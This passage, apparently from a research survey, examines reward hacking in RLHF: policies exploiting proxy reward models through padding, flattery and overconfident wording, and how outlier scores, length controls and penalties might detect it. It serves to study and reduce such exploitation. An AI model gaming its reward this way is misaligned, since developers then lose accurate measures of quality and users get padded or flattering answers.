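Some tasks need no gold model because a rule determines the right answer, as in the GSM8K test by Yu and colleagues. Reward hacking also occurs on these tasks, so it isn't just an artifact of learned gold models. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) optimized policies against process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. The policies reached near-perfect scores while their true accuracy stagnated, and part of the gain in reward came from style.

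*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared several faulty proxies with an exact oracle on a task about attributing decisions to their causes. In the runs where the policy hacked the proxy, the gap between the proxy's score and the true score widened from the first steps. Another proxy gave scores far below the true ones but did not harm the policy, so a large error in level does not always matter.

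An exact rule can still reward the wrong thing. On five real rule sets, the hacked model in that study had the best overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It cited causes indiscriminately and so missed very few, with a recall of 0.965. Exact answers also cover only part of what people want, since a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning or be badly explained.

Using a written rubric as the gold score is a compromise, but it covers more tasks. *Rubric Dropout* takes its gold score from a separate benchmark's rubrics, and in the medical run the gap between proxy and gold widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. The initial gap may exist only because the benchmark was harder, so the 15-point increase is more informative than the size of the gap.

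When the gold score only marks answers right or wrong, an experimenter has to convert the proxy reward to a probability before computing its error. They can fit a logistic curve that predicts correctness from the proxy reward on the initial policy's responses, then define the error as the predicted probability minus the gold score, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the predicted probability is 0.8, the error is −0.2 for a correct answer and 0.8 for an incorrect one, so even a perfectly calibrated proxy has noisy errors on single responses. Correlations between outlier scores and error will therefore be lower than with a continuous gold reward, and results from the two kinds of gold score aren't directly comparable.

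The most useful design would apply a gold model to a task that also has exact answers. The gold model would label the proxy's training data, and an experimenter could compare its scores with the exact answers to find where it misjudges correctness. The experimenter could then check whether those mistakes become more common on optimized responses, and whether the same feature space is still the better predictor of error when exact answers replace gold scores.

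## Whether the correlation is only response length

Even when the error is measured correctly, an outlier score can correlate with it only because both grow with response length. Optimization often makes responses longer, proxies often reward length more than they should, and a response's features change with its length. Longer responses can then have larger errors and larger outlier scores, even if the scores carry no information beyond the token count. One feature space might therefore predict error better than another only because its scores track length more closely.

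### Length in responses and rewards

The classic evidence comes from *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (answers to open-ended questions, with human labels), Stack (technical answers, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with automatically generated preferences).

| Dataset | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Correlation of proxy reward with length |
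|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 63.1% | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, the labels favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Balancing the training data by length didn't reliably help. On RLCD, it lowered the correlation between score and length only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, it lowered the correlation to −0.13 but also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. These correlations are averages over sets of eight responses to the same prompt.

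Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards responses for being close to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting WebGPT policy to the initial one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. (The annotators were language models, which may favour long answers themselves.)

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found the same bias by splitting a test set of human preferences according to whether the better response was longer or shorter. Their standard reward model was right 86.8% of the time when the better response was longer and 39.3% when it was shorter, a difference that its overall accuracy of about 70% doesn't show. They then trained a reward model with two heads, one for length and one for quality, and used only the quality head. That head's scores had a correlation of −0.03 with length and an accuracy of 69.2%.

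The bias has since become smaller and less predictable. Newer reward models tend to penalize verbose answers, as the previous section described. When Fein and colleagues scored 64 responses to each of 512 held-out prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correlation between reward and length within a prompt averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across five reward models. The comparison with 2023 is rough because the prompts and policies differ. Proxies in synthetic setups may also lack the newer models' careful data curation, so an experimenter should measure the correlation for the proxy at hand.

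Length also complicates the results for the compressed preference representation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* plots average response length over training for Llama2-7B policies on two sets of prompts. Answers were shorter under InfoRM, as noted earlier, and adding the Mahalanobis penalty shortened them further. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck filters out irrelevant information. But the standard policies, which gave longer answers, also had the highest share of outliers, so the results are equally consistent with the distance partly measuring length. GPT-4's hacking labels don't settle the question, because verbose text is labeled as hacking.

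### Length in the features

Mean pooling affects distance in two opposing ways. Suppose each token's vector is a fixed vector for the response plus independent noise. Averaging over T tokens divides the noise variance by T, so a 400-token response has a quarter of the noise variance of a 100-token one. Long responses then look less like outliers than short ones. But token vectors may drift with position. If a feature averages 0 over the first 100 tokens and 1 after that, its mean is 0 for a 100-token response, 0.5 for 200 tokens and 0.75 for 400. In this case, longer responses are farther from a reference set of short ones.

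Length also matters for last-token pooling. If the reference responses end around token 100 and the optimized ones around token 230, the states being compared come from different positions and summarize different amounts of text.

A response truncated at the generation limit stops mid-sentence, so its last token is an arbitrary word instead of an end marker. Last-token features could make it an outlier for that reason alone. Optimization makes truncation more common by pushing responses toward the limit, and the initial Stack policy was already close to it. A text encoder may also have its own input limit. If it reads only the first 512 tokens, later text can't affect the distance, although it may affect both the proxy and gold scores. An experimenter should record which responses hit either limit and repeat the analysis without them.

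Dividing a score by length doesn't guarantee that the score is independent of length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, studied scores that estimate a language model's uncertainty from its token probabilities. A sequence's probability shrinks as tokens are added, so long outputs look uncertain. Perplexity and mean token entropy average over tokens to avoid this, but in their tests both fell as outputs got longer, so long outputs looked more certain.

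### Length as a rival predictor

The simplest check is to use token count as an outlier score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) included this baseline in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, which tested eight uncertainty scores on question answering. They labelled answers as correct or incorrect in seven ways and measured how well each score separated the two groups. Length alone was competitive with real uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap or text-vector similarity with a reference answer. But it came last when a language model judged correctness, the labelling method that agreed best with human annotators.

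The paper also proves why this happens. Label errors that are independent of the uncertainty score move its measured performance toward chance without favouring any method. But if the errors correlate with the score, for example because both depend on length, they can change which method looks best. A gold model with a length bias would distort a comparison of feature spaces in the same way.

Partial correlation goes further than a baseline, because it asks what a score adds once length is known. It is the correlation between what remains of the error and of the outlier score after subtracting the best straight-line prediction of each from length. If r_es, r_el and r_sl are the correlations of error with score, error with length and score with length, it equals

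r_es·l = (r_es − r_el · r_sl) / √( (1 − r_el²)(1 − r_sl²) )

Suppose error correlates with length at 0.70, score A correlates with error at 0.60 and with length at 0.80, and score B correlates with error at 0.50 and with length at 0.30. The numerator of the partial correlation between score and error, controlling for length, is then 0.60 − (0.80 × 0.70) = 0.04 for A and 0.50 − (0.30 × 0.70) = 0.29 for B.

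| Predictor | Correlation with error | Correlation with length | Partial correlation with error | Correlation with error when combined with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.70 | 1 | undefined | 0.70 |
| Score A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Score B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.76 |

Token count predicts gold-reward error better than score A does, and adding A to the token count improves the prediction by less than 0.01. Score B contains predictive information that length doesn't, although A looks better at first.

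The adjustment for length has to be made at the same level as the correlation, for example among responses to one prompt at one checkpoint. Across the checkpoints of a single run, length, outlier score and error may all rise together so smoothly that the partial correlation depends on tiny deviations from the trend. Comparing many runs is better. *ODIN* varied the reinforcement learning settings and found that policies with similar average response lengths differed in how often GPT-4 preferred them to the initial policy. An experimenter could measure gold reward instead and check whether, among runs with similar average lengths, those with higher outlier scores have larger errors.

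### Holding length constant

#### Matching

Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much PPO raised the proxy reward within each bin. On WebGPT, these within-bin gains accounted for only 2% of the total increase, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. This method does not assume any particular relationship between reward and length, but it requires the initial and optimized policies to produce responses of similar length. Few did on WebGPT and Stack, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together. The within-bin share on WebGPT then rose to 15%.

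For an outlier score, the bins would have to separate prompts and checkpoints as well as lengths, which would leave few responses in each. If the lengths of 16 responses to a prompt span 200 tokens, a 20-token bin holds fewer than two responses on average. A practical alternative is to pair responses that share a prompt and checkpoint and differ in length by only a few tokens, then correlate the difference in outlier score with the pairwise error.

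#### Generating responses of one length

Optimizing at a fixed length prevents length from confounding the correlation, but it can be hard to do. When Singhal and colleagues penalized length during PPO, the reward did not rise on WebGPT and Stack. Training worked on RLCD, but the average length still rose from 59 to 72 tokens. Cutting every response off at the same token makes the lengths equal but leaves sentences unfinished, which brings back the truncation problem.

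Length is easier to control in best-of-n. An experimenter can sample many responses to a prompt, keep those within about 10 tokens of the median response length, and choose the one with the highest proxy reward. This provides little evidence about very long responses, since it excludes them.

#### Removing length from the features

Another approach is to take length out before computing the distance. Using the reference set, an experimenter fits a straight line that predicts each feature from length, subtracts the prediction and computes the Mahalanobis distance from what is left. This has an exact interpretation. If D(z, L) is the distance when length L is added to the feature vector z as an extra coordinate, then

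D²(z, L) = ( (L − μ_L) / σ_L )² + D²(z given L)

where μ_L and σ_L are the mean and standard deviation of length in the reference set and the last term is the length-free distance. If length is an exact linear function of the features, the ordinary distance already includes the first term.

For a 230-token response and a reference set with mean 100 and standard deviation 26, that term is 25. Like the proxy reward's own contribution to the distance, it is easy to miss in a single response, because the distance has a standard deviation of 64 in 2,048 dimensions. Averaging over 1,000 responses reduces that to about 2, which makes the 25 easy to detect. The distance can therefore follow length closely across checkpoints even if it hardly depends on length for single responses. The effect on single responses could be much larger if length shifts many features in nonlinear ways.

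The fitted lines may also be unreliable at lengths the reference set doesn't cover. One remedy is to ask the initial policy for longer answers and add them to the reference set.

To reduce verbosity bias, Fein and colleagues use the edit from the previous section to remove a single direction from the reward model's last-token vectors. This cut the average within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval prompts, and from 0.076 to 0.007 on grade-school mathematics. Much of length's effect on the reward therefore seems to lie along one direction. The Mahalanobis distance can still depend on length after the edit, because it uses every direction, while the reward depends only on the features' component along the head's weights. They also note that some reward models encode the same bias along several directions, and they built a new direction for AlpacaEval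 instead of reusing the one from mathematics. After any such edit, the experimenter should check that the new distance no longer varies with length.

### Where a straight line fails

Partial correlation removes only the linear effect of length, but outlier distances tend to depend on length nonlinearly because very short and very long responses are both unusual. Suppose three responses have 50, 100 and 150 tokens, outlier scores of 1, 0 and 1, and errors of 1, 0 and 1. Score and error each have zero correlation with length, so the partial correlation stays at 1 even though length determines both. Matching responses by length or adjusting for a curve instead of a line would reveal this.

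A flexible curve can still fail if it is fitted across all prompts together instead of within each prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested a published method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length over all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation between reward and length across all responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, four of the five reward models now had negative correlations, and three of those were larger in magnitude than before the correction. Because best-of-n chooses among responses to the same prompt, the correction made length bias worse for those three models in that setting.

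*ODIN* points out that the covariance between reward and length also keeps shifting during training as the policy's responses change. A slope fitted to the initial policy's responses may therefore remove too much or too little of the length effect later.

### When length is how the policy exploits the proxy

Adjusting for length can hide a useful signal, because padding may be how the policy exploits the proxy. Suppose the gold reward is a response's quality q and the proxy reward is q + 0.01L, where L is the number of tokens. The error is then 0.01L, and an outlier score that rises in proportion to length predicts it perfectly. Adjusting for length removes this correlation entirely, so an experimenter who looked only at the adjusted result would wrongly conclude that the score doesn't predict the error.

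This objection is correct about the warning, but it doesn't show that the features are good. In the example, counting tokens works just as well and needs no neural network. Whether a score that only follows length gives the right warning also depends on the direction of the proxy's bias. If the proxy reward were q − 0.01L, as it might be if the reward model penalized verbosity, the score would be highest on the responses that the proxy underrates most.

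Length can also be related to real quality. Singhal and colleagues note that longer answers may be more informative, and Vashurin and colleagues found that quality depends on length in some tasks. On grade-school mathematics, longer answers were more often wrong, probably because harder problems need more steps. Summaries became slightly better as they got longer, and the quality of translations hardly changed. For translation, they therefore subtract the linear trend of uncertainty with length. For the other two tasks, they also fit the trend of quality with length on labelled examples and put it back:

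corrected uncertainty = u − û(L) − q̂(L)

Here û(L) and q̂(L) are the uncertainty and quality predicted from length alone. Subtracting predicted quality raises the uncertainty at lengths where answers tend to be bad.

The same idea would work for reward error, with the predicted error at each length added back instead. But uncertainty and quality have different units, so adding the terms gives them arbitrary weights. A regression that predicts the error from both length and the outlier score fits the weights to the data. The last column of the table above gives the in-sample correlation between the regression's predictions and the error. An experimenter should fit the regression on some runs and test it on others.

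The unadjusted correlation shows whether a score would have been useful as a warning for a particular kind of run. Claiming that one feature space represents the proxy's mistakes better than another requires the correlation adjusted for response length. A comparison of feature spaces should report both, along with the result for length alone. If the ranking reverses after adjustment, as it does for A and B, then A is the better predictor by itself and B is the better addition to a token count.

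### Reward bias substitution

Preventing the policy from using length can also change which mistakes it exploits. Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases where a correction to one bias in the reward redirects optimization toward other features that correlate with it, without improving the true reward. They demonstrated it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reward model was one of the Skywork models with 8 billion parameters, and the reward was

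r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs for each value. From the lowest penalty to the highest:

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and the policy's tendency to give in to users showed no statistically significant change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty that removed the reward's length problem also caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues explain that shorter answers leave less room for hedging, and that reward models tend to favour confident answers. Trivia accuracy could also have fallen for a simpler reason,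 since a policy trained to be brief may skip reasoning that would have led it to the right answer.

Length also correlates with agreement with users. The researchers examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery in some settings, though it did not clearly do so in the GRPO runs.

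Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction to a reward model can produce identical results on fixed test data whether it succeeds, shifts the bias or lowers the true reward, because the outcome also depends on the policy developers later optimize. They therefore recommend running best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run against the corrected reward and measuring the optimized responses. At a minimum, developers should track length, expressed confidence, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and correctness, and repeat the test with at least two initial policies from different model families. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out a shift in bias. Even the full set of measurements could miss a shift to a feature that developers don't track.

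Fixing response length may change which mistakes the policy makes, so the feature space that best predicts gold-reward error at fixed length might not be the best one when the policy is free to write more. Tracking the same features in both experiments would show whether the mistakes have changed. An experimenter can also check whether an outlier score simply follows expressed confidence.

The penalized runs would make a good test because they reversed the usual relationship between length and quality. Responses became shorter as trivia accuracy fell, so a score that rises with token count would have fallen as the policy got worse. An experimenter could repeat this in a synthetic setup by training one policy with a length penalty and one without, then checking whether the outlier score rises with gold-reward error in both.

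## How to compare two feature spaces fairly

An off-the-shelf text encoder and a reward model differ in architecture, pretraining text, number of dimensions and usual pooling. If one predicts gold-reward error better than the other, any of these could be the reason. A fair test uses a single network and changes only whether it has had preference training. Most parts of such a test have precedents:

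| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Label data with a gold model, train several proxies and optimize against each by best-of-n and reinforcement learning | Standard in synthetic setups |
| 2. Compute features for every response with the same network at four stages of training | New proposal |
| 3. Give all feature spaces the same number of dimensions and regularize the covariance | Standard in statistics |
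| 4. Choose layers and settings on some runs and test on others | Published for other questions |
| 5. Correlate outlier score with error among responses with similar proxy rewards | New proposal, with one partial precedent |
| 6. Resample runs and prompts to get an interval for the difference between correlations | Published for other kinds of data |
| 7. Use each score to reject responses and to penalize a policy, then measure gold reward | Published for single scores, new as a comparison of features |

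### The same network at four stages

The experimenter saves the network after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and after preference training, then adds a copy with random weights. The experimenter runs the same responses through each version and takes vectors from the same layer. The reference set, pooling and distance formula also stay the same.

The comparison includes the fine-tuned version because a reward model has often learned to write answers before it learns to score them. If the fine-tuned features predict error as well as the reward-model features, preference training added nothing useful for predicting error. A public instruction-tuned model is a poor choice for the fine-tuned version because its developers have often already trained it on preferences.

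Features from a random network provide a baseline. Such a network still maps different tokens to different vectors, so distances between its features can reflect length, repetition or strange characters. Random features recovered a few points of accuracy in the GSM8K test by Yu and colleagues, so the baseline may be well above zero.

Pooling needs more care, since the last token suits a reward model and the mean suits most pretrained models. Running every version with both kinds of pooling shows the effect of training when pooling is fixed, and which combination works best. The choice of layer needs the same treatment. *TrustMix* (2026) found that intermediate layers improved Mahalanobis detection in deeper networks, and it used the same layer for its own method and a competing one when it compared them on classification.

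The reference responses shouldn't come from the proxy reward model's training set. The proxy was trained on those responses and may represent them differently from new ones, a problem the pretrained version doesn't have. Using new responses from the same source avoids this problem.

### RewardUQ and the limits of fixed data

The nearest published comparison is *RewardUQ*, which tested four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. One of them, the Bayesian linear head, trains a linear reward on frozen features z and computes

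u = √( zᵀH⁻¹z )

where H adds up the products of feature differences between chosen and rejected responses, plus a small constant on the diagonal. This is nearly the last-layer score of Zhang, Ton and colleagues, but with the paired differences that Zhu and colleagues use. The researchers applied it to features from ordinary Qwen3 models and from the Skywork reward models built on them. They then trained on three preference datasets and evaluated on RewardBench, a fixed set of preference pairs.

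Methods that use frozen features did much better with the Skywork models than with ordinary Qwen3 features, where they fell behind methods that fine-tune the network. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but not all. The researchers conclude that many earlier studies would have done better to start from a model already trained as a reward model.

This favours reward-model features, but the main measure mixes accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the uncertainty intervals of the two rewards don't overlap. If w is the share of correct predictions, and CT and CF are the shares that are confident and correct or confident and wrong, the score is

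CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

Suppose a model is confident in half of its correct predictions and half of its wrong ones, so its confidence carries no information about whether it is right. It scores 0.20 if it is right 80% of the time, but 0.06 if it is right 60% of the time. The Skywork models had higher accuracy, which could explain part of their advantage. An outlier-score comparison avoids this problem by using the same proxy throughout and changing only the features used to measure distance.

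*RewardUQ* also measured calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with how often the predictions come true. The average gap was usually below 0.10. For uncertainty bounds, it counted only violations, so a model that always gives bounds of 0 and 1 gets a perfect result. (The main score counteracts this by rewarding confident correct predictions.)

A reward model can be well calibrated on a fixed set of pairs and still have large errors on responses that become common under optimization. Suppose 1% of the pairs contain a kind of response that the model gives a 90% chance of winning but that wins only 10% of the time. Those pairs add at most 0.008 to the calibration error. If optimization makes them half of all comparisons, they can add 0.4.

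Wen, Lou and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024) measured how well accuracy on fixed pairs predicts the results of optimization. They trained ten reward models with different shares of flipped labels and used each one as the gold model for the other nine. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the gold reward gained by optimizing against it was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

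A closer precedent for testing uncertainty scores comes from robotics. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to predict the movements of simulated robots, then trained policies inside these learned simulators. The policies can exploit a simulator's mistakes much as a language model exploits a proxy. The researchers tested several uncertainty measures on recordings of other policies and on the behaviour of the five most exploitative policies. For disagreement within an ensemble, measured as a standard deviation, the rank correlations with true prediction error were:

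| Simulated robot | Recorded data | Exploitative policies |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Hopper | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correlation fell sharply for one robot and not at all for the other, and there was no way to tell which from the recorded data. But the ranking of the measures changed little, so fixed data may still be useful for shortlisting scores. Lu and colleagues also found that successful measures tracked prediction error better than they tracked distance from the training data, and could indicate confidence even on data far from it. This is a reason to judge outlier scores by how well they predict error rather than how well they detect drift.

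### Covariance in many dimensions

The Mahalanobis distance depends on estimating small variances well, but the sample covariance matrix can be badly wrong even when the reference set is large enough to make it invertible. Ledoit and Wolf (2012) explain in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* that the matrix's largest eigenvalues (the variances along its main axes) tend to be too large and its smallest too small.

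The size of the problem is easy to work out for Gaussian features. If the true variance is 1 in all of 2,048 directions and the reference set has 2,500 responses, the estimated variances range from roughly 0.009 to 3.6. Some directions then get more than 100 times their proper weight by chance. New responses from the same distribution also look like outliers:

| Reference responses | Average squared distance of new responses, relative to the true value |
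|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5.6 |
| 4,096 | 2.0 |
| 20,480 | 1.1 |

The reference responses have an average ratio of almost exactly 1 because the covariance was estimated from them, so checking the distance on the reference set would not reveal the problem.

*A shrinkage estimation for large dimensional precision matrices using random matrix theory* (2012) describes a correction that multiplies the inverse by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of reference responses. This roughly corrects the average, but it can't improve the ranking of responses because it multiplies every squared distance by the same number. The simplest effective remedy is a larger reference set, which is easy to obtain when the initial policy can generate it.

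#### Matching the number of dimensions

With the same reference set, the covariance estimate is better for an encoder with 1,024 dimensions than for one with 4,096, and the smaller encoder's outlier scores could predict gold-reward error better for that reason alone. Principal component analysis removes this advantage by keeping the same number of high-variance directions in each space. Four stages of one network already have equal dimensions, but they may still differ in how many directions have meaningful variance.

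*ReMaD* (2026) uses a similar truncation because large pretrained models can have many features that a given dataset barely uses, and the Mahalanobis distance magnifies their noise. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) drops only directions with almost no variance, to make the covariance invertible.

Truncation can also remove the signal. In the earlier example of invented details, the reference responses contained none, so principal component analysis would discard the direction that reveals the error. The experimenter should therefore try several sizes, such as 64, 256 and 1,024 components, as well as the full space if the reference set is large enough. The same number of components may retain 95% of the variance in one space and 70% in another, so both percentages are worth reporting.

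#### Regularizing the covariance

A common method is linear shrinkage, which replaces the sample covariance S with

S* = (1 − a)·S + a·m·I

where m is the average eigenvalue, I is the identity matrix and the data determine a, a number between 0 and 1. As *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025) explains, this keeps the directions of S, pulls their variances toward a common value and always gives an invertible matrix.

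For example, if the variances are 4 and 0.01 and a is 0.1, they become 3.8 and 0.21. The squared distance of a response one unit away along the narrow direction then falls from 100 to about 5. This helps if the narrow direction is noise, but hurts if fine-tuning shrank a direction that still reveals errors. Ledoit and Wolf's nonlinear method adjusts each variance separately and may work better when the true variances differ greatly, as they usually do in neural features.

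Constants should be chosen by the same rule in every feature space rather than fixed at the same value, because adding 0.01 to each variance could swamp the variances in one space and barely affect those in another whose vectors are ten times longer. For the same reason, the unit-length scaling proposed by Müller and Hein should be applied to all the spaces or to none.

### The proxy reward inside the distance

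As noted earlier, reward-model features have a built-in advantage, because with a linear head the squared Mahalanobis distance includes the proxy reward:

D² = ( (p − p̄) / s )² + D²_rest

where p is the proxy reward and p̄ and s are its mean and standard deviation in the reference set. The error, p − g, also contains p, so distance and error can correlate even if D²_rest is pure noise.

Matching dimensions makes this worse. A proxy reward four standard deviations above average adds 16 to the squared distance. That increase is hard to notice in 2,048 dimensions, but it is easy to see in 64 if the retained components include the reward direction, because the squared distances of ordinary responses then have a standard deviation of only about 11.

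#### Comparing responses with equal proxy rewards

One remedy is to pair responses from the same checkpoint to the same prompt whose proxy rewards differ by less than, say, 0.1 standard deviations. With 16 responses per prompt and normally distributed rewards, about seven pairs per prompt will qualify on average. The experimenter then correlates the difference in outlier score with the difference in error.

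When two responses have the same proxy reward, the difference in their errors is the difference in their gold rewards with the sign reversed. The test therefore checks whether the more distant response has the lower gold reward. A useful score should pass, because if the proxy is less reliable far from the data, a high reward there is more likely to be a mistake.

Bukharin and colleagues provide a partial precedent. Before interpreting how disagreement related to gold reward, they showed that their ordinary and adversarial responses had similar proxy rewards, but they compared whole sets of responses instead of pairs.

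#### Removing the reward direction

The other remedy is to subtract the first term of the formula and use D²_rest. With a regularized covariance S*, the subtraction is exact only if s² = φᵀS*φ, where φ is the head's weight vector. For features without a reward head, the experimenter can remove the proxy reward from each feature by linear regression, as for response length. On reward-model features, the regression gives the same result as the subtraction.

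Deleting only the component of each vector along φ is not enough, because the distance may still correlate with the proxy reward through other features. Even the full adjustment removes only linear dependence on the proxy reward, so matching is the better main test.

A third control is a second reward model, trained on the same labels as the proxy with a different random seed but never used to optimize the policy. If the proxy's features predict error and the second model's don't, the proxy's advantage comes from its features containing the optimized reward rather than from representing preferences better.

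The results should still include the uncontrolled correlation, next to the correlation between error and proxy reward alone. A high proxy reward can be a good warning of error, but you can see it without computing an outlier score. Response length needs the same treatment.

### Separate runs for choosing settings

Eight layers, two kinds of pooling, three dimensions and two choices of vector scaling give 96 versions of each score. If all 96 are useless and their measured correlations vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best will still show a correlation of about 0.25. Real versions resemble each other, which reduces the effect, but a researcher who tries 96 versions of one feature space and two of another still gives the first a large advantage.

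Every feature space should get the same set of candidate settings, and the final test should use runs that played no part in choosing among them. For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues use half of the prompts to decide whether to limit n and at what value, then measure the benefit on the other half. For outlier scores, the tuning and test sets should share no proxies or prompts. All responses in a run are scored by the same proxy, so a setting could fit that proxy's mistakes and fail on another.

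Both halves should include responses from best-of-n and PPO, because the two methods lead to different responses. Wen and colleagues found that the most informative test pairs for best-of-n compared middling responses with poor ones, while those for PPO compared good responses with middling ones. A layer chosen on best-of-n data may therefore be the wrong one for PPO. Testing how well settings transfer between the two methods would also be informative.

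A reasonable plan is to train five proxies for choosing settings and at least ten more for the test, each on a fresh sample of preference data. The design of Wen and colleagues requires fewer models, since ten reward models give 90 gold-proxy pairs. But those pairs contain only ten independent models, all from the same base, so 90 overstates the sample size.

### An interval for the difference

Every run includes a response to every prompt, which statisticians call a crossed design. Responses from the same run share the proxy's mistakes, and responses to the same prompt share its difficulty, so treating 100,000 responses as independent would make almost any difference between feature spaces look certain.

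*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) handles crossed data by resampling the rows and columns of a table separately. Here, the rows are runs and the columns are prompts:

1. Compute the correlation between outlier score and error in each feature space, using the same responses, and take the difference.
2. Draw as many runs as the test contains, at random and with replacement. A drawn run brings all its checkpoints.
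3. Draw prompts in the same way.
4. Count each combination of run and prompt as many times as the two draws imply. If a run came up twice and a prompt three times, each of that run's responses to that prompt counts six times.
5. Recompute both correlations on this sample and take the difference again.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences forms the interval.

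The multiplication in step 4 follows the worked example in *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018). If the correlation uses pairs of responses, the pairs should be formed before resampling, so that no response is paired with its own copy.

A fair comparison must use the same resamples to compute each feature space's correlation between outlier score and gold-reward error. Suppose each correlation has a standard error of 0.05 and the two differ by 0.08. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8 across resamples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.02 to 0.14. Treating them as independent would widen the interval to −0.06 to 0.22, which includes zero, so the difference could look like chance.

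No bootstrap can be exact for crossed data, as *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) notes, but resampling both factors usually gives intervals that are slightly too wide, which is safer than too narrow. With too few runs, however, the intervals are too narrow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found this with three runs, while ten runs per task gave good intervals when the results were combined across many tasks. Ten runs on a single dataset may therefore still be too few, and generating more responses from the same runs won't help much.

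The experimenter should also decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If the threshold is 0.05 and the interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.03, the two spaces are equally good for practical purposes. An interval from −0.20 to 0.25 is too wide to show whether they differ by that much.

### Measures tied to use

Correlation counts every response, but most uses of an outlier score depend on a few extreme ones. Three further measures cover them.

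#### Finding the largest errors

The experimenter marks the 5% of responses with the largest gold-reward errors and checks how many of them are among the 10% with the highest outlier scores. In 1,000 responses, 50 would have large errors, and a random selection of 100 would include about five of them. If the 100 responses with the highest outlier scores include 30, the score is useful for choosing what to send to human reviewers, even if it ranks the other 900 responses badly.

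#### Rejecting outliers

For best-of-n, one can discard the 10% of each prompt's candidates with the highest outlier scores, then choose the remaining candidate with the highest proxy reward. Discarding the same share for every feature space makes them comparable even when their distance scales differ. Discarding a random 10% shows the effect of having fewer candidates, and discarding the 10% with the largest true errors shows the most that any score could achieve.

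Choosing the most typical response and ignoring the proxy, which worked well for Yu and colleagues, should be another baseline.

#### Optimizing with the penalty

The most demanding test is to train a policy on p − γU, where U is the outlier score and γ is its weight, and measure how much gold reward the policy gains. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar standard in its theory, where it evaluates a learned reward by the true reward of the resulting policy instead of by prediction error on reference data.

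To compare results across proxies and gold models, the experimenter can use the ratio from Wen and colleagues:

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

Here J is average gold reward, π₀ is the initial policy, π is the policy under test and π* is a policy trained the same way on the gold reward. If π₀, π and π* have average gold rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1.5, the ratio is 0.4. A policy trained with a KL penalty to the same final divergence should serve as a baseline.

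The form of the penalty also matters. In reward-model features, a response whose proxy reward is z standard deviations above the mean has a distance D of at least z. If the policy could move freely in that space, a penalty of γD would prevent any increase in proxy reward when γ is above s, the standard deviation of the proxy reward, and would never stop the increase when γ is below s. A penalty of γD² would stop it at z = s/(2γ). This relationship between reward and distance is not guaranteed in pretrained features, so a comparison should try both penalties in every space and choose between them on the tuning runs.

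### Why a good correlation can fail under optimization

A score that predicts error well in an ordinary run can fail as a penalty, because the penalty changes which responses the policy produces. Suppose a policy can write three kinds of answer, and γ is 1:

| Answer | Gold reward | Proxy reward | Error | Outlier score | Proxy reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
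| Padded | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Flattering | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

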